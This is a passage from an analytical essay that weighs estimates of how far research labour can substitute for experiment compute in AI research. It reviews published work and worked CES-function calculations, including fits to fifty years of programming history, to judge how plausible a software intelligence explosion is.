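The match between software and hardware progress is also looser than it sounds. At the low end of Grace's 50–100% range, software progressed at half the rate of hardware, and compiler optimisation improved at less than a tenth of the rate. In the study of many families of algorithms, hardware improved for all of them, but close to half saw basically no improvement on large problems over several decades, while about a quarter doubled in efficiency more than once a year. People who study algorithmic progress tend to choose fields where algorithms have improved, so the published cases probably make the match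 look closer than it is.

Separating the effect of compute from the effect of the number of researchers would require a period when one grew and the other did not. In the same discussion, Davidson agreed that separating them would be valuable, but thought it very hard when both had risen together. The matching rates are therefore weak evidence about σ, though they are a good reason to doubt any estimate of r that ignores compute.

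### Algorithms that need scale

Hardware can also inflate r by making an algorithm more valuable after its discovery. A scale-dependent algorithm helps little or not at all in small training runs but helps a lot in large ones. The best-known example is the Transformer, the network design behind current language models, which replaced the older LSTM design.

Epoch AI's 2026 review of software progress describes experiments by Hans Gundlach and colleagues that compare Transformers with LSTMs at different scales. A modern Transformer needed 6.3 times less computation than an LSTM to reach the same performance at 10^15 arithmetic operations of training, and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. At that rate, every tenfold increase in scale multiplies the advantage by about 2.6. Extending the trend to 10^23 operations, close to the largest training runs in the researchers' data, gives a total gain of more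 than 20,000-fold.

Most of that gain came from switching to the Transformer and from better balancing the size of a network against the amount of text it learns from. The many other innovations the team tested added very little. On this account, the industry made a few important discoveries and then benefited from them over many years by buying more chips.

The evidence for this is suggestive but limited. The experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, so the 20,000-fold figure depends on a trend holding for another five orders of magnitude. That figure also implies progress of only 2.23-fold a year, well below most estimates for the industry, so something else must have contributed.

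Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented numbers to show how the problem affects r. Suppose researchers discover a method that makes small training runs 1.1 times as efficient and large ones four times as efficient. If their company then scales up, it will measure a fourfold gain, or two doublings. If research input doubled once over the same period, r would appear to be 2. But a company with fixed compute would have gained only a factor of 1.1, or about 0.14 doublings, so its r would be about 0.14.

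Davidson nevertheless thinks the effect on r is small, because AI companies probably compare new algorithms with recent ones, and compute grows only modestly in between. In another invented example, a company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Its 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 operations to match the new model, so the new algorithms appear 3.3 times more efficient. At the 2025 scale, they might be only 2.5 times more efficient. Using that figure instead would lower r by about a quarter, much less than the drop from 2 to 0.14.

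This is a good answer for companies that measure progress the way Davidson describes, though he is guessing that they do. It gives less support to the published estimates, which often compare models many years apart. It also doesn't address Eth and Davidson's 2025 point that each increase in scale may have made new discoveries easy, because nobody had tried to design algorithms for that scale before. Measuring the benefit at last year's scale does not show how many of this year's ideas researchers would have found without the larger machines.

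### Estimates and data from 2026

Epoch AI's review finds that estimates of software progress in language models range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Its best guess is about 10-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold. Forethought relied partly on an older estimate of about 3-fold. Because ten is about three squared, replacing 3-fold with 10-fold roughly doubles the estimated growth rate of efficiency, and so roughly doubles r in the simple formula. Allowing for scale-dependent algorithms lowers r again. The review does not calculate the net effect, but its author ended up thinking an explosion was less likely than before.

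Much of the progress may have come from better training data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of public datasets and published designs from each year between 2019 and 2025. Over that period, better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. That is far slower than most estimates for the largest models, as expected if many improvements depend on scale. But Patel and Han used at most 10^19 operations and fairly easy tests, and covered only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text.

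If better data matter most, fixed hardware might be less of an obstacle, because people can filter and organise text without larger training runs. But some of the best data come from other AI models. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a small language model that learned from a larger one called BERT. DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's abilities and took 3% of the computation to train, but that figure excludes the computation used to train BERT. Part of the apparent gain from data therefore comes from computation used earlier.

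The strongest recent evidence that software can progress without larger training runs comes from Anthropic. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, states that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in AI capabilities in recent years. He reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that were the most capable in the world at the time, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. He adds that outsiders have usually overestimated the models' training compute. If their overestimates are larger for newer models, their estimates of software progress would be too low. An earlier forum post, *My picture of the present in AI*, also guessed that algorithms account for most of overall progress, perhaps 60% or 80%.

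Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives some of Kaplan's figures. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet predicted text almost equally well after pretraining but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. The differences in score came largely from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than OpenAI's reasoning model o3 but scored lower on the index, at 137 against 149. Anthropic tested the models under different conditions, so small gaps in these scores mean little.

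Kaplan's data are evidence against the idea that recent progress came mainly from applying old discoveries at ever larger scales. They are much weaker evidence that progress would continue if the compute available for experiments stayed fixed. A company can keep its training runs the same size while using far more chips on experiments to decide what to put into them, and Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

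## Estimates of how far compute and research labour replace each other

Forecasts of a software intelligence explosion depend on how well research labour can replace experiment compute. Published estimates of the elasticity of substitution between the two, σ, range from about zero, where extra researchers add nothing, to about 2.6, where progress has no speed ceiling. Some forecasters assume a Cobb-Douglas function (σ = 1) instead of estimating σ, but they disagree about how much weight to give compute.

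### A value borrowed from manufacturing

The argument started with a 2014 estimate by the economists Oberfield and Raval, who studied how easily American manufacturers replace workers with capital such as machines and put σ at about 0.7. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), which models the effect of cheap AI on workers in developing countries, cites a range of 0.5 to 0.7 from a 2021 version of their work, but cautions that the range describes traditional capital, not AI.

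Epoch AI used the figure of 0.7 for σ to argue that a software intelligence explosion would die out before software became ten times as efficient. It acknowledged that nobody had a good estimate of σ for AI research, but pointed out that labour and capital are complements in much of the economy.

Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's reply, was unsure where the tenfold limit came from and reconstructed the argument from the CES function. He rounded ρ to −0.4, gave compute and labour equal weight, and found a maximum speed of about six times today's pace. Without the rounding, the maximum is 5 times today's pace for a σ of 0.7 and 2 times for a σ of 0.5.

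The total gain can exceed tenfold even if the pace of progress has a low ceiling. If software efficiency now triples every year, progress at five times that pace would make software ten times as efficient in about five months. Epoch AI's conclusion therefore also requires that ideas become harder to find so fast that progress slows to well below the ceiling.

Other economic estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, according to Davidson. The corresponding ceilings range from just under 2 to about 100, so a forecast based on one of these estimates depends heavily on which one the forecaster chooses.

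### Davidson's objections and the replies

Davidson thinks nearly all of these estimates exaggerate how much of a bottleneck compute is. One reason is that most of them measure what happens soon after the supply of labour changes. Estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, and a Cobb-Douglas function describes long-run economic growth well. In 2003 the economist Charles Jones suggested that firms need time to invent production methods suited to a new mix of inputs. Davidson argues that fast-thinking AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks, so the long-run value might apply almost at once.

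The weakness in this argument is that finding a research method that needs less compute is itself a research problem. Testing the method may take experiments, which faster thinking does not shorten. The long-run record also comes from economies in which capital kept growing, so it doesn't show how well firms adapt when one input stays fixed.

Davidson also disputes the sceptics' claim that progress depends on experiments close in size to the largest training runs. He thinks laboratories might learn enough from experiments that use an ever smaller share of their compute. He adds that the largest runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world could run significantly fewer experiments near that size than ten years earlier. Progress in algorithms should have slowed if those experiments were the bottleneck, but it did not.

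That is some evidence against a strict limit, but the number of researchers grew over the same period, which may have made up for the fall in experiments. The size of that fall is also uncertain. In a later online discussion, Davidson guessed that the number of near-frontier experiments a laboratory could run had fallen only a bit, or perhaps not at all.

His preferred range for ρ, between −0.2 and 0, comes mainly from thinking about the ceiling directly. He finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, because unlimited researchers could save a lot of compute by designing better experiments, stopping unpromising ones early, running smaller ones and optimising every part of training. A washing-machine factory has no equivalent of running a smaller experiment, so estimates from manufacturing may miss much of this.

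The range is therefore a restated judgement about how fast research could go, and it depends on giving compute and labour equal weight. If compute had two-thirds of the weight, a ρ of −0.2 would imply a ceiling of only 7.6, which Davidson would reject. A ceiling of 30 would then require a ρ of about −0.12. Davidson acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling, and he thinks that position is worth exploring.

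His main objection seems to be that AI can improve in several ways, and only one of them has to avoid the compute bottleneck. Researchers might design better experiments, learn from small experiments, build better tools around an existing model, or use models to produce training data for their successors. Each approach would have its own ρ, and laboratories would move to whichever made the best use of abundant labour.

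This is a strong reason not to treat σ as a single constant. But an approach that needs little compute helps only while it keeps producing improvements. Better tools around a fixed model might bring large gains for a few months and then run out, and researchers would have to return to methods that need experiments.

Davidson also mentions an extreme case in which unlimited AI researchers do a neural network's arithmetic in their heads and so need no separate compute for experiments. This would remove the ceiling in principle, but the researchers would themselves run on chips and use vastly more computation than the experiment they replaced.

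Overall, Davidson puts the chance of an explosion despite compute bottlenecks at 10–40%. By an explosion he means that effective training compute, which counts both chips and software efficiency, grows at least 100,000-fold in less than a year without more hardware. He previously assumed that ρ was zero, and now thinks that was probably a bit too high.

### Estimating σ from what laboratories buy

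Whitfill and Wu tried to replace the borrowed value with an estimate based on how AI laboratories respond when compute becomes cheaper relative to researchers.

Suppose a laboratory pays a wage w for each unit of labour, L, and a price p for each unit of experiment compute, K. If it wants to do a given amount of research as cheaply as possible, the last dollar it spends on compute must add as much research as the last dollar it spends on labour. Otherwise it could save money by shifting spending from one to the other. In the CES function, the value of an extra unit of compute relative to an extra unit of labour is

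[α/(1 − α)] × (K/L)^(−1/σ).

At the lowest cost, this ratio equals p/w. Rearranging and taking logarithms gives

ln(K/L) = σ ln(w/p) + σ ln[α/(1 − α)].

The last term is a constant. If a researcher plots ln(K/L) against ln(w/p) for many laboratories and years, the slope of the best-fitting line is an estimate of σ.

Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages. If σ were 0.5, a laboratory would buy about 3 times as much compute per researcher, and its spending on compute relative to wages would fall by about two-thirds. If σ were 1, it would buy 10 times as much compute per researcher, and relative spending would stay the same. If σ were 2, it would buy 100 times as much, and relative spending would rise tenfold.

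Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations from DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that time compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the laboratories bought far more of it per employee. They estimated σ at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which would make compute and labour strong substitutes, with no speed ceiling.

The result reverses if researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs. Whitfill and Wu therefore also estimated a version in which the input is the number of such experiments. A frontier-size experiment costs p multiplied by the compute in a frontier training run, T. Putting that cost into the equation in place of p gives

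ln(K/L) = σ ln(w/p) + (1 − σ) ln T + constant.

In this version, the estimate of σ was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model does not allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would add nothing unless the laboratory could also run more frontier-size experiments.

An invented example shows how the same purchases can produce such different estimates. Suppose wages stay constant, the price of compute falls to a quarter, and a laboratory responds by buying 36 times as much experiment compute per researcher, which implies a σ of about 2.6. But if the largest training runs have grown 100-fold, a frontier-size experiment now costs 25 times as much, and the laboratory can run only 36% as many per researcher. That is a small cut for such a large price increase, so it implies a σ of about 0.3.

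### How far the laboratory data can be trusted

Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates with different samples and methods. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Sample or method | σ with all experiment compute | σ with frontier-size experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
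| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Using differences in local wages | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

Their description of the results as qualitatively similar throughout understates the differences in the middle column. Changing how they calculated compute prices lowered σ from 2.58 to 0.89, which would make compute and research labour complements and implies a ceiling of about 325. The estimate for 2020 onwards is also too imprecise to rule out a σ of 1 or less.

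The standard errors in the table are probably too small, because methods that allow for similarities within each company work poorly with only four companies. Whitfill and Wu also calculated larger standard errors of 0.66 and 0.42 for the main estimates, to reflect their doubts about the data. With these, the 95% range for the frontier version reaches about 0.7, the manufacturing value.

Compute for research is the weakest part of the data. *The Information*, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024. Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company in every year. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate, that 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to final training runs and 90% to experiments.

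The total also looks much too low. In an online discussion, one critic calculated that the method puts OpenAI's research compute at about $30 million for a period when it spent at least $1 billion. An error of the same proportion in every year would not change the slope, and therefore σ, but an error whose proportion grew or shrank as compute became cheaper would change both.

Using a fixed ratio is a bigger problem for the frontier version. If research compute is always a third of training compute, laboratories with the same training compute also have the same research compute. Once the calculation adjusts for training compute, only the number of employees can vary on the left-hand side of the equation. The estimate of −0.10 therefore means only that laboratories with a given amount of training compute did not employ fewer people when wages were higher relative to the price of compute. If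 headcounts had never changed, the method would have given a σ of exactly zero, whatever the true value was.

This also undermines a reason Whitfill and Wu give for taking the frontier version seriously. They argue that if the simpler version were correct, adjusting for training compute should not change the estimate of σ. But in their data, the estimate almost has to change, because training compute is research compute multiplied by three. The near-zero estimate is therefore weak evidence that frontier-size experiments are a bottleneck, though they may still be one.

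A different problem with the figure of 2.58 is that laboratories may have bought more compute per researcher for reasons other than price. A company that suddenly raises billions of dollars can rent chips faster than it can find and train good researchers. Chips also became cheaper in the same years that investors became enthusiastic about AI, so what looks like substitution could be the result of a shortage of researchers. Using differences in local wages was meant to address such problems, but it does not remove the effect of a company growing faster than it can hire.

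Better algorithms matter too, because they have made effective compute cheaper even faster than the rental price suggests. Allowing for the quality of algorithms, A, changes the simpler equation to

ln(K/L) = σ ln(w/p) + (σ − 1) ln A + constant.

If A grew as fast as the ratio of wages to compute prices, a slope of 2.58 would mean that σ was about 1.8, so the two inputs would still be substitutes, but weaker ones.

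Better algorithms also make explosive growth depend less on σ. If they make experiments and AI researchers cheaper at the same rate, both inputs grow together, and the condition for explosive growth in Whitfill and Wu's model becomes φ + λ > 1, whatever the value of σ. Whitfill and Wu accepted this point when readers raised it. The point does not hold if researchers must keep experimenting at the frontier.

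Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive, which seems right. The data are consistent with both strong substitution and a severe bottleneck, because the answer depends on how large a useful experiment has to be, which the study did not measure.

### Inputs that grew by very different amounts

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, raised a simpler objection to a low σ in an online exchange with Davidson. He estimated that in the 13 years after AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, the compute available for AI experiments grew by a factor of about 100 million, while the labour in frontier research grew by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. If the two were strong complements, labour should by now be so scarce that extra compute is almost useless. Companies should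 also be spending a falling share of their budgets on compute as it gets cheaper, but they are spending more.

In 2024 OpenAI reportedly spent $1 billion on research compute and $700 million on salaries, so compute made up 59% of the total. If ρ is −0.4 and compute per researcher has grown 10,000-fold since 2012, the CES function implies that compute's share was about 98% in 2012. That seems far too high, because the researchers who built AlexNet that year trained it on two graphics cards made for video games.

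One reply was that compute became much cheaper, so even with low substitution laboratories should have bought more of it per researcher, unless the two were perfect complements. This explains the rising ratio of compute to labour but not compute's rising share of spending, which the function allows only if σ is above 1. A defender of low substitution could also say that researchers became more productive in ways that headcounts miss, but the gain would have to be enormous to match the improvement in chips.

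Davidson found Greenblatt's objection compelling against the simple version of the model and became more confident that ρ is above −0.2. He thought the objection was weaker if the relevant input is the number of near-frontier experiments, because that number has hardly grown. Laboratories would have to spend more and more on compute to run the same number. Davidson guessed that research labour had grown perhaps 100-fold in a decade, or 10-fold after allowing for less able recruits and duplicated work. With a ρ of −0.4, a tenfold increase in labour would reduce the effect of one percent more labour from 0.5% to about 0.28%. An additional researcher would then be less valuable than before but still well worth hiring, which fits what laboratories do.

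Greenblatt's other argument applies to both versions. He imagined a company that has OpenAI's computers, but whose staff think ten times more slowly and whose best researcher is only as good as OpenAI's median one. He expected it to progress perhaps ten times more slowly than OpenAI. If so, it would be a strange coincidence if the benefits of better and faster researchers stopped at exactly the level OpenAI's staff have reached.

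Davidson considered this probably the best argument against the frontier version. Someone defending that version would have to claim that the slow researchers would gain nothing from more compute because they couldn't use what they already had. That seems doubtful, since they could still run every experiment at a larger scale or have the computer search through many designs. But the argument is a thought experiment, and the tenfold slowdown is a guess.

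### Forecasts that assume the weights

With a Cobb-Douglas function, a forecaster needs only the weights on compute and labour. Greenblatt gives his in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, published in 2026. He makes the pace of software progress proportional to

labour^0.55 × compute^0.45,

and he also considers labour weights of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. An earlier version gave compute a weight of 0.4. It rested on a guess that researchers with a tenth of the compute would work about 2.5 times more slowly once they had adapted, since 10^0.4 is about 2.5.

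Greenblatt intends the function for increases of less than about 30-fold, and he uses "more labour" to mean that every employee works faster. Hiring ten times as many people would help much less than having the same people work ten times as fast, because some research steps have to be done in sequence. An estimate of what fast AI researchers could do therefore shouldn't be applied directly to a large number of slow ones.

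Ho and Whitfill based their two-thirds weight for compute on spending. When a company minimizes its costs, each input's share of spending equals its weight. OpenAI's reported budget gives compute a 59% share. Counting only research staff, but including their equity and a broader set of research costs, raises that share to about 75%. Ho and Whitfill used the average of the two. Their figure agrees well with a separate estimate, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models.

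Spending shares are informative only if companies spend their money well. A critic of Whitfill and Wu guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would raise its output 1.5-fold, while doubling its chips would raise it only 1.18-fold. Those figures would give labour about 70% of the weight, even though AI companies seem to spend more on chips. The guess may be wrong, or companies may be unable to hire as many good researchers as they would like at the salaries they pay, in which case labour's share of spending understates its importance.

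In *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, Douglas and Verstyuk (2025) give labour a higher weight than the other estimates do. They found that American research and development organisations spend about 80% of their value added on employees, so they gave labour a weight of 0.8 and compute 0.2. They then compared the resulting function with several decades of data on papers, patents, computer chess and other measures of AI progress. They fitted only the overall level of each series, and the function explained 88% of the variation in papers, 93% in patents and 66% in image classification.

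The close fit is less impressive than it looks, because almost any two series that grow steadily for decades will match well once their levels are aligned. The function also predicts the pace of AI progress less well. Papers and patents doubled about every ten years over the full period, but an index of machine-learning benchmarks doubled every two and a half to three years. Douglas and Verstyuk suggest that part of the difference arose because AI's share of all computing grew, while their data assume it stayed constant.

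The weight of 0.8 also fits a typical research organisation better than an AI laboratory. Value added excludes what an organisation buys from other companies, so a laboratory that rents its chips from a cloud provider could spend 80% of its value added on salaries and still spend more on compute than on staff. For present-day AI research, Ho and Whitfill's weight of two-thirds for compute is based on more relevant data.

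At the other extreme, Whitfill and two colleagues assume in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) that experiment compute is the only input to algorithmic progress, with no role for labour. They do so partly because this is plausible and partly because it simplifies the calculation.

The table shows the pace of software progress that each set of values implies when research labour grows and compute stays fixed. The figures are multiples of today's pace.

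| Source | σ | Weight on compute | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Douglas and Verstyuk | 1 | 0.20 | 6.3 | 251 |
| Whitfill and Wu, all compute | 2.58 | 0.50 (assumed here) | 4.6 | 330 |
| Redwood Research | 1 | 0.45 | 3.5 | 45 |
| Whitfill and Wu, different compute prices | 0.89 | 0.50 (assumed here) | 2.9 | 16 |
| Forethought, low end of preferred range | 0.83 | 0.50 | 2.8 | 10 |
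| Oberfield and Raval, manufacturing | 0.70 | 0.50 (assumed here) | 2.4 | 4.5 |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1 | 0.67 | 2.2 | 10 |
| Whitfill and Wu, frontier-size experiments | about 0 | any | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | not applicable | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

For a tenfold increase in labour, the weights matter at least as much as σ. Ho and Whitfill's function has no speed ceiling, but at that scale it gives a smaller gain than the manufacturing estimate that sceptics prefer. With 1,000 times the labour, σ matters much more, and the manufacturing estimate is close to its ceiling of 5.

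Even a small weight on compute could decide whether progress keeps accelerating. Tadepalli, whose model leaves out experiment compute, estimates that the returns from making AI researchers cheaper to run are 1.07, barely above the threshold of 1 needed for progress to keep accelerating. Adding experiment compute as a fixed Cobb-Douglas input with a weight of only 0.2 would lower the returns to about 0.86. But the 95% interval before that adjustment is 0.45 to 2.52, so continued acceleration would still be possible.

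### Randomising staff and compute

The main problem is that laboratories choose how many people and chips to use for reasons that also affect their progress, and better data on spending would not solve it. Whitfill and Wu therefore plan to run randomised experiments. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies should randomly vary how much labour and experiment compute each research team gets, then compare how much progress the teams make. Ho and Whitfill earlier proposed a simpler version that varies only the compute.

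Varying both inputs has an important advantage. Suppose some teams get ten times the usual labour, some get ten times the compute, some get both and the rest get neither. If compute and labour have equal weights and nobody duplicates anyone else's work, the CES function predicts these results:

| σ | Only labour × 10 | Only compute × 10 | Both × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 10 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 10 |
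| 1 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 10 |

A difference between the two middle columns would show that the weights were unequal. If the teams with ten times as much of both made less than ten times the progress, the shortfall would measure how much members of large teams duplicate work or get in each other's way. Without those teams for comparison, a company that saw little benefit from extra researchers might blame a lack of compute when the problem was coordination.

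The experiment would be expensive, and progress is hard to measure. A team might find nothing for months and then make one discovery worth more than everything else in the trial, so a company would need many teams or a narrow task with frequent results. Teams can also use ideas from elsewhere in the company, so a shortage of compute would look less harmful in the trial than it would be if every team faced it.

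Cunningham and colleagues suggest reducing the cost by replacing the extra human researchers with AI systems. This would also make it practical to raise labour 100-fold or 1,000-fold, which is closer to the conditions of an explosion, but the method would work only for research that AI systems can already do well. The cheapest option they propose is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. But doubling one input has nearly the same effect whether σ is 0.5 or 1, and few managers could judge their team's progress precisely enough to tell the difference.

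## What elasticity programming history implies, and how far to trust it

Programming offers more than fifty years of data on compute and labour, compared with only about ten for research at AI laboratories. Fitting a CES function to the programming record gives rough estimates of σ from about 0.6 to slightly above 1, depending mostly on how much more productive programmers became and how much computing mattered to their work at the start. The fits below are illustrative calculations with assumed growth rates, not published estimates.

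### Fitting the CES function to fifty years

Suppose compute per programmer doubled every two years for 50 years, a 34-million-fold increase (2^25 ≈ 3.4 × 10^7). Between 1972 and 2003 the same rate gives 46,000-fold, well inside the range of 500 to 290,000 that prices and spending allow. Suppose also that faster computers caused all the growth in output per programmer. With labour fixed at 1 and equal weights on compute and labour, the CES function becomes

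Y = [0.5 K^ρ + 0.5]^(1/ρ).

Here K is 3.4 × 10^7 and Y is the gain in output, so ρ is the only unknown, and we can find it by trial and error. If ρ is −0.3, K^ρ is 0.0055, the sum in brackets is 0.503, and Y is 9.9. A tenfold gain in output therefore implies a ρ of about −0.30.

The table gives results for three possible productivity gains. The largest extends Smaragdakis's rule, that productivity doubles every six years, to all 50 years. The other two are guesses that allow for improvements in quality that the large project databases don't measure. The last column applies each ρ to AI research, assuming equal weights, fixed compute and unlimited labour.

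| Gain in output per programmer | ρ | σ | Speed ceiling for AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 320 | −0.08 | 0.92 | about 4,000 |
| 10 | −0.30 | 0.77 | about 10 |
| 3 | −0.63 | 0.61 | about 3 |

In the lower two rows, the ceiling is almost the same as the gain. This is because compute and labour play the same role in the function, and a 34-million-fold increase in compute is close enough to infinite that these programmers have already reached their own ceiling. In the top row, they are still far below that ceiling.

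The databases' own figures fit badly. A gain of only 1.3-fold over the 50 years, which is the gain the Finnish data show over a shorter period, would imply a σ of 0.27. QSM and ISBSG both found a fall in output, which no value of σ fits, because more compute never reduces output in a CES function.

### How important computing was at the start

A model with no ceiling fits the 320-fold gain equally well. If σ is 1 (a Cobb-Douglas function) and compute has a weight of one-third, output grows by K^(1/3), or 322-fold. The match is exact because compute doubles every two years and output every six. A Cobb-Douglas function also fits the tenfold gain if compute's weight is 0.13, and the threefold gain if it is 0.06. The growth in compute and output is therefore not enough to distinguish a low σ from a low weight.

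Spending shares from the 1950s give an independent estimate of the weight. Backus's figures for the cost of programmers and the machine time spent on debugging imply that a computer centre in 1954 spent at most 25 to 50 cents on computing for development for each dollar of programmers' pay, so compute made up at most 20% to 33% of development spending.

Backus and colleagues attributed two-thirds of total cost to preparing problems, which leads to a similar figure. If the programmers and the computer each cost $1, preparation cost $1.33. The programmers accounted for $1 of that and machine time for the other 33 cents, or 25% of the preparation cost.

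The next table repeats the fits with lower starting weights for programming. The figures in brackets are the resulting ceilings for AI research, which still has equal weights.

| Gain in output | Compute's weight 0.20 | Compute's weight 0.33 | Compute's weight 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 320 | σ = 1.08 (none) | σ = 1.00 (none) | σ = 0.92 (4,000) |
| 10 | σ = 0.94 (about 100,000) | σ = 0.86 (69) | σ = 0.77 (10) |
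| 3 | σ = 0.84 (35) | σ = 0.73 (7) | σ = 0.61 (3) |

For a tenfold gain, lowering the weight from a half to a fifth raises the ceiling from 10 to about 100,000. The 1954 figures support the lower weights, and so a higher σ. But they may understate how much computing mattered, because managers rationed machine time, so an extra hour on the computer was probably worth more to a programmer than it cost.

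### What spending shares imply

Spending can also provide an estimate of σ that needs no measure of output, which is a big advantage given how badly the output measures disagree. The cost-minimising condition that Whitfill and Wu apply to AI laboratories implies that

(spending on compute) / (spending on pay) is proportional to (w/p)^(σ − 1),

where w is the wage and p the price of compute. Rearranged for changes over time, it gives

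σ = 1 + ln(change in spending ratio) / ln(change in w/p).

Backus made a similar inference when he wrote that programming's share of costs would obviously grow as computers got cheaper, but this is true only if σ is below 1.

A reasonable starting ratio is 33 cents of development computing per dollar of pay. No good figure exists for recent spending, so the first column of the table below is hypothetical. At Nordhaus's average rate of about 50% a year, computing became about 640 million times cheaper over 50 years. The slower, quality-adjusted price series fell about 5,000-fold in 31 years, and at the same rate it would fall about 900,000-fold in 50. The calculation ignores real wage growth, and including it would move σ slightly closer to 1.

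| Recent compute spending per $1 of pay (hypothetical) | σ, Nordhaus's prices | Output gain from machines | σ, slower prices | Output gain from machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 cents | 1.00 | 160 | 1.00 | 31 |
| 10 cents | 0.94 | 21 | 0.91 | 7.4 |
| 1 cent | 0.83 | 3.8 | 0.74 | 2.2 |
| 0.1 cents | 0.71 | 2.0 | 0.58 | 1.5 |

In the 1-cent row, the spending ratio falls to 3% of its original value. With Nordhaus's prices, σ is 1 + ln(0.03)/ln(6.4 × 10^8), or 0.83, and ρ is −0.21. Each programmer gets 19 million times as much compute (3% of 640 million). With these values and a starting weight of 0.25 on compute, the CES function gives the 3.8-fold gain in output that cheaper machines alone would have produced.

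For a developer who earns $150,000, a laptop costing $1,000 a year is about 0.7 cents per dollar of pay. With servers included, it seems plausible that an ordinary software company spends 1 to 10 cents on computing per dollar of pay. This range corresponds to values of σ from 0.74 to 0.94, which imply ceilings from about 8 to nearly 60,000 for AI research with equal weights.

Cheaper machines would then have made programmers about 2 to 21 times as productive. If Smaragdakis's rule held for 50 years, most of the 320-fold gain must have come from something else, such as better languages and reusable code. The first fit, which credited the whole gain to machines, also overestimates computing budgets. With equal starting weights, it predicts that employers still spend 23 cents on development computing per dollar of pay, or $35,000 a year for that developer. The threefold fit predicts less than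 $3 a year, which is too low.

Spending shares taken from Boehm's curve of hardware and software costs give a much lower σ. Hardware spending falls from $5.25 per dollar of software in 1955 to 28 cents in 1973. With Nordhaus's prices, that implies a σ of 0.60. Including the forecast for 1985 raises it to 0.68, close to the manufacturing estimate.

The agreement with manufacturing is a coincidence, because the curve includes machines that customers bought and because its forecast failed. Cragon's figures would put σ near 1 for the decade to the early 1980s. Forecasters then moved the date, and according to *Hardware/Software cost ratio folklore*, figures in a 1984 report implied that software would take 84% of the US Defense Department's computing budget by 1990. The belief in a long decline in hardware's share has lasted. Vienneau (2013) wrote in a blog post, which lists Boehm's article among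 its references, that this share of system costs had fallen for decades.

### Similar calculations in print

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of σ between programmers' labour and the computers they develop on. The closest in method is Whitfill and Wu's work, whose data let them compare companies and try different samples. The programming calculation allows neither, because it uses only one figure from 1954 and one hypothetical figure for the present, but it has the advantage of covering a far larger change in prices.

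METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, makes the inference in reverse, starting from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24. METR then assumes a production function and works out how much more research each person did. If the function is Cobb-Douglas and coding took half of working time before AI, each person did √8, or about 2.8, times as much research. Research per person more than doubled in every model METR tried, provided that the new code is as good and as concise as the old.

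METR's result changes only from about 2.5 to 3.0 when σ between coding and other research work varies from 0.25 to 2.6. This insensitivity is good for METR's purpose, but it makes counting code a poor way to estimate σ. This σ also describes substitution between two kinds of work, not between labour and compute.

A model of the whole economy suggests why σ for programming is hard to interpret. *Hardware and software* (2024), published by the Brookings Institution, divides inputs into those that perform physical actions and those that supply instructions. Human thought and computer programs both supply instructions, so they can replace each other. But instructions are useless without something to carry them out, so the two groups are complements. The paper derives this from a physical argument and compares the resulting growth model with American data for 1968–2019.

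Compute complements programmers' labour when it runs instructions they have written, and substitutes for it when it runs compilers, which generate instructions that programmers would otherwise have to write. A single elasticity of substitution (σ) for programming averages these two uses, and the average may not apply to AI research, where most experiment compute goes into producing measurements.

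### Reasons the estimates may be too high

The most serious problem with the output fits is that they count improvements that came from tools and people as gains from faster machines. If other causes account for half the growth rate in the 320-fold case, faster machines produced only an 18-fold gain. With equal weights, σ then falls from 0.92 to 0.81, and the ceiling for AI research from 4,000 to 19.

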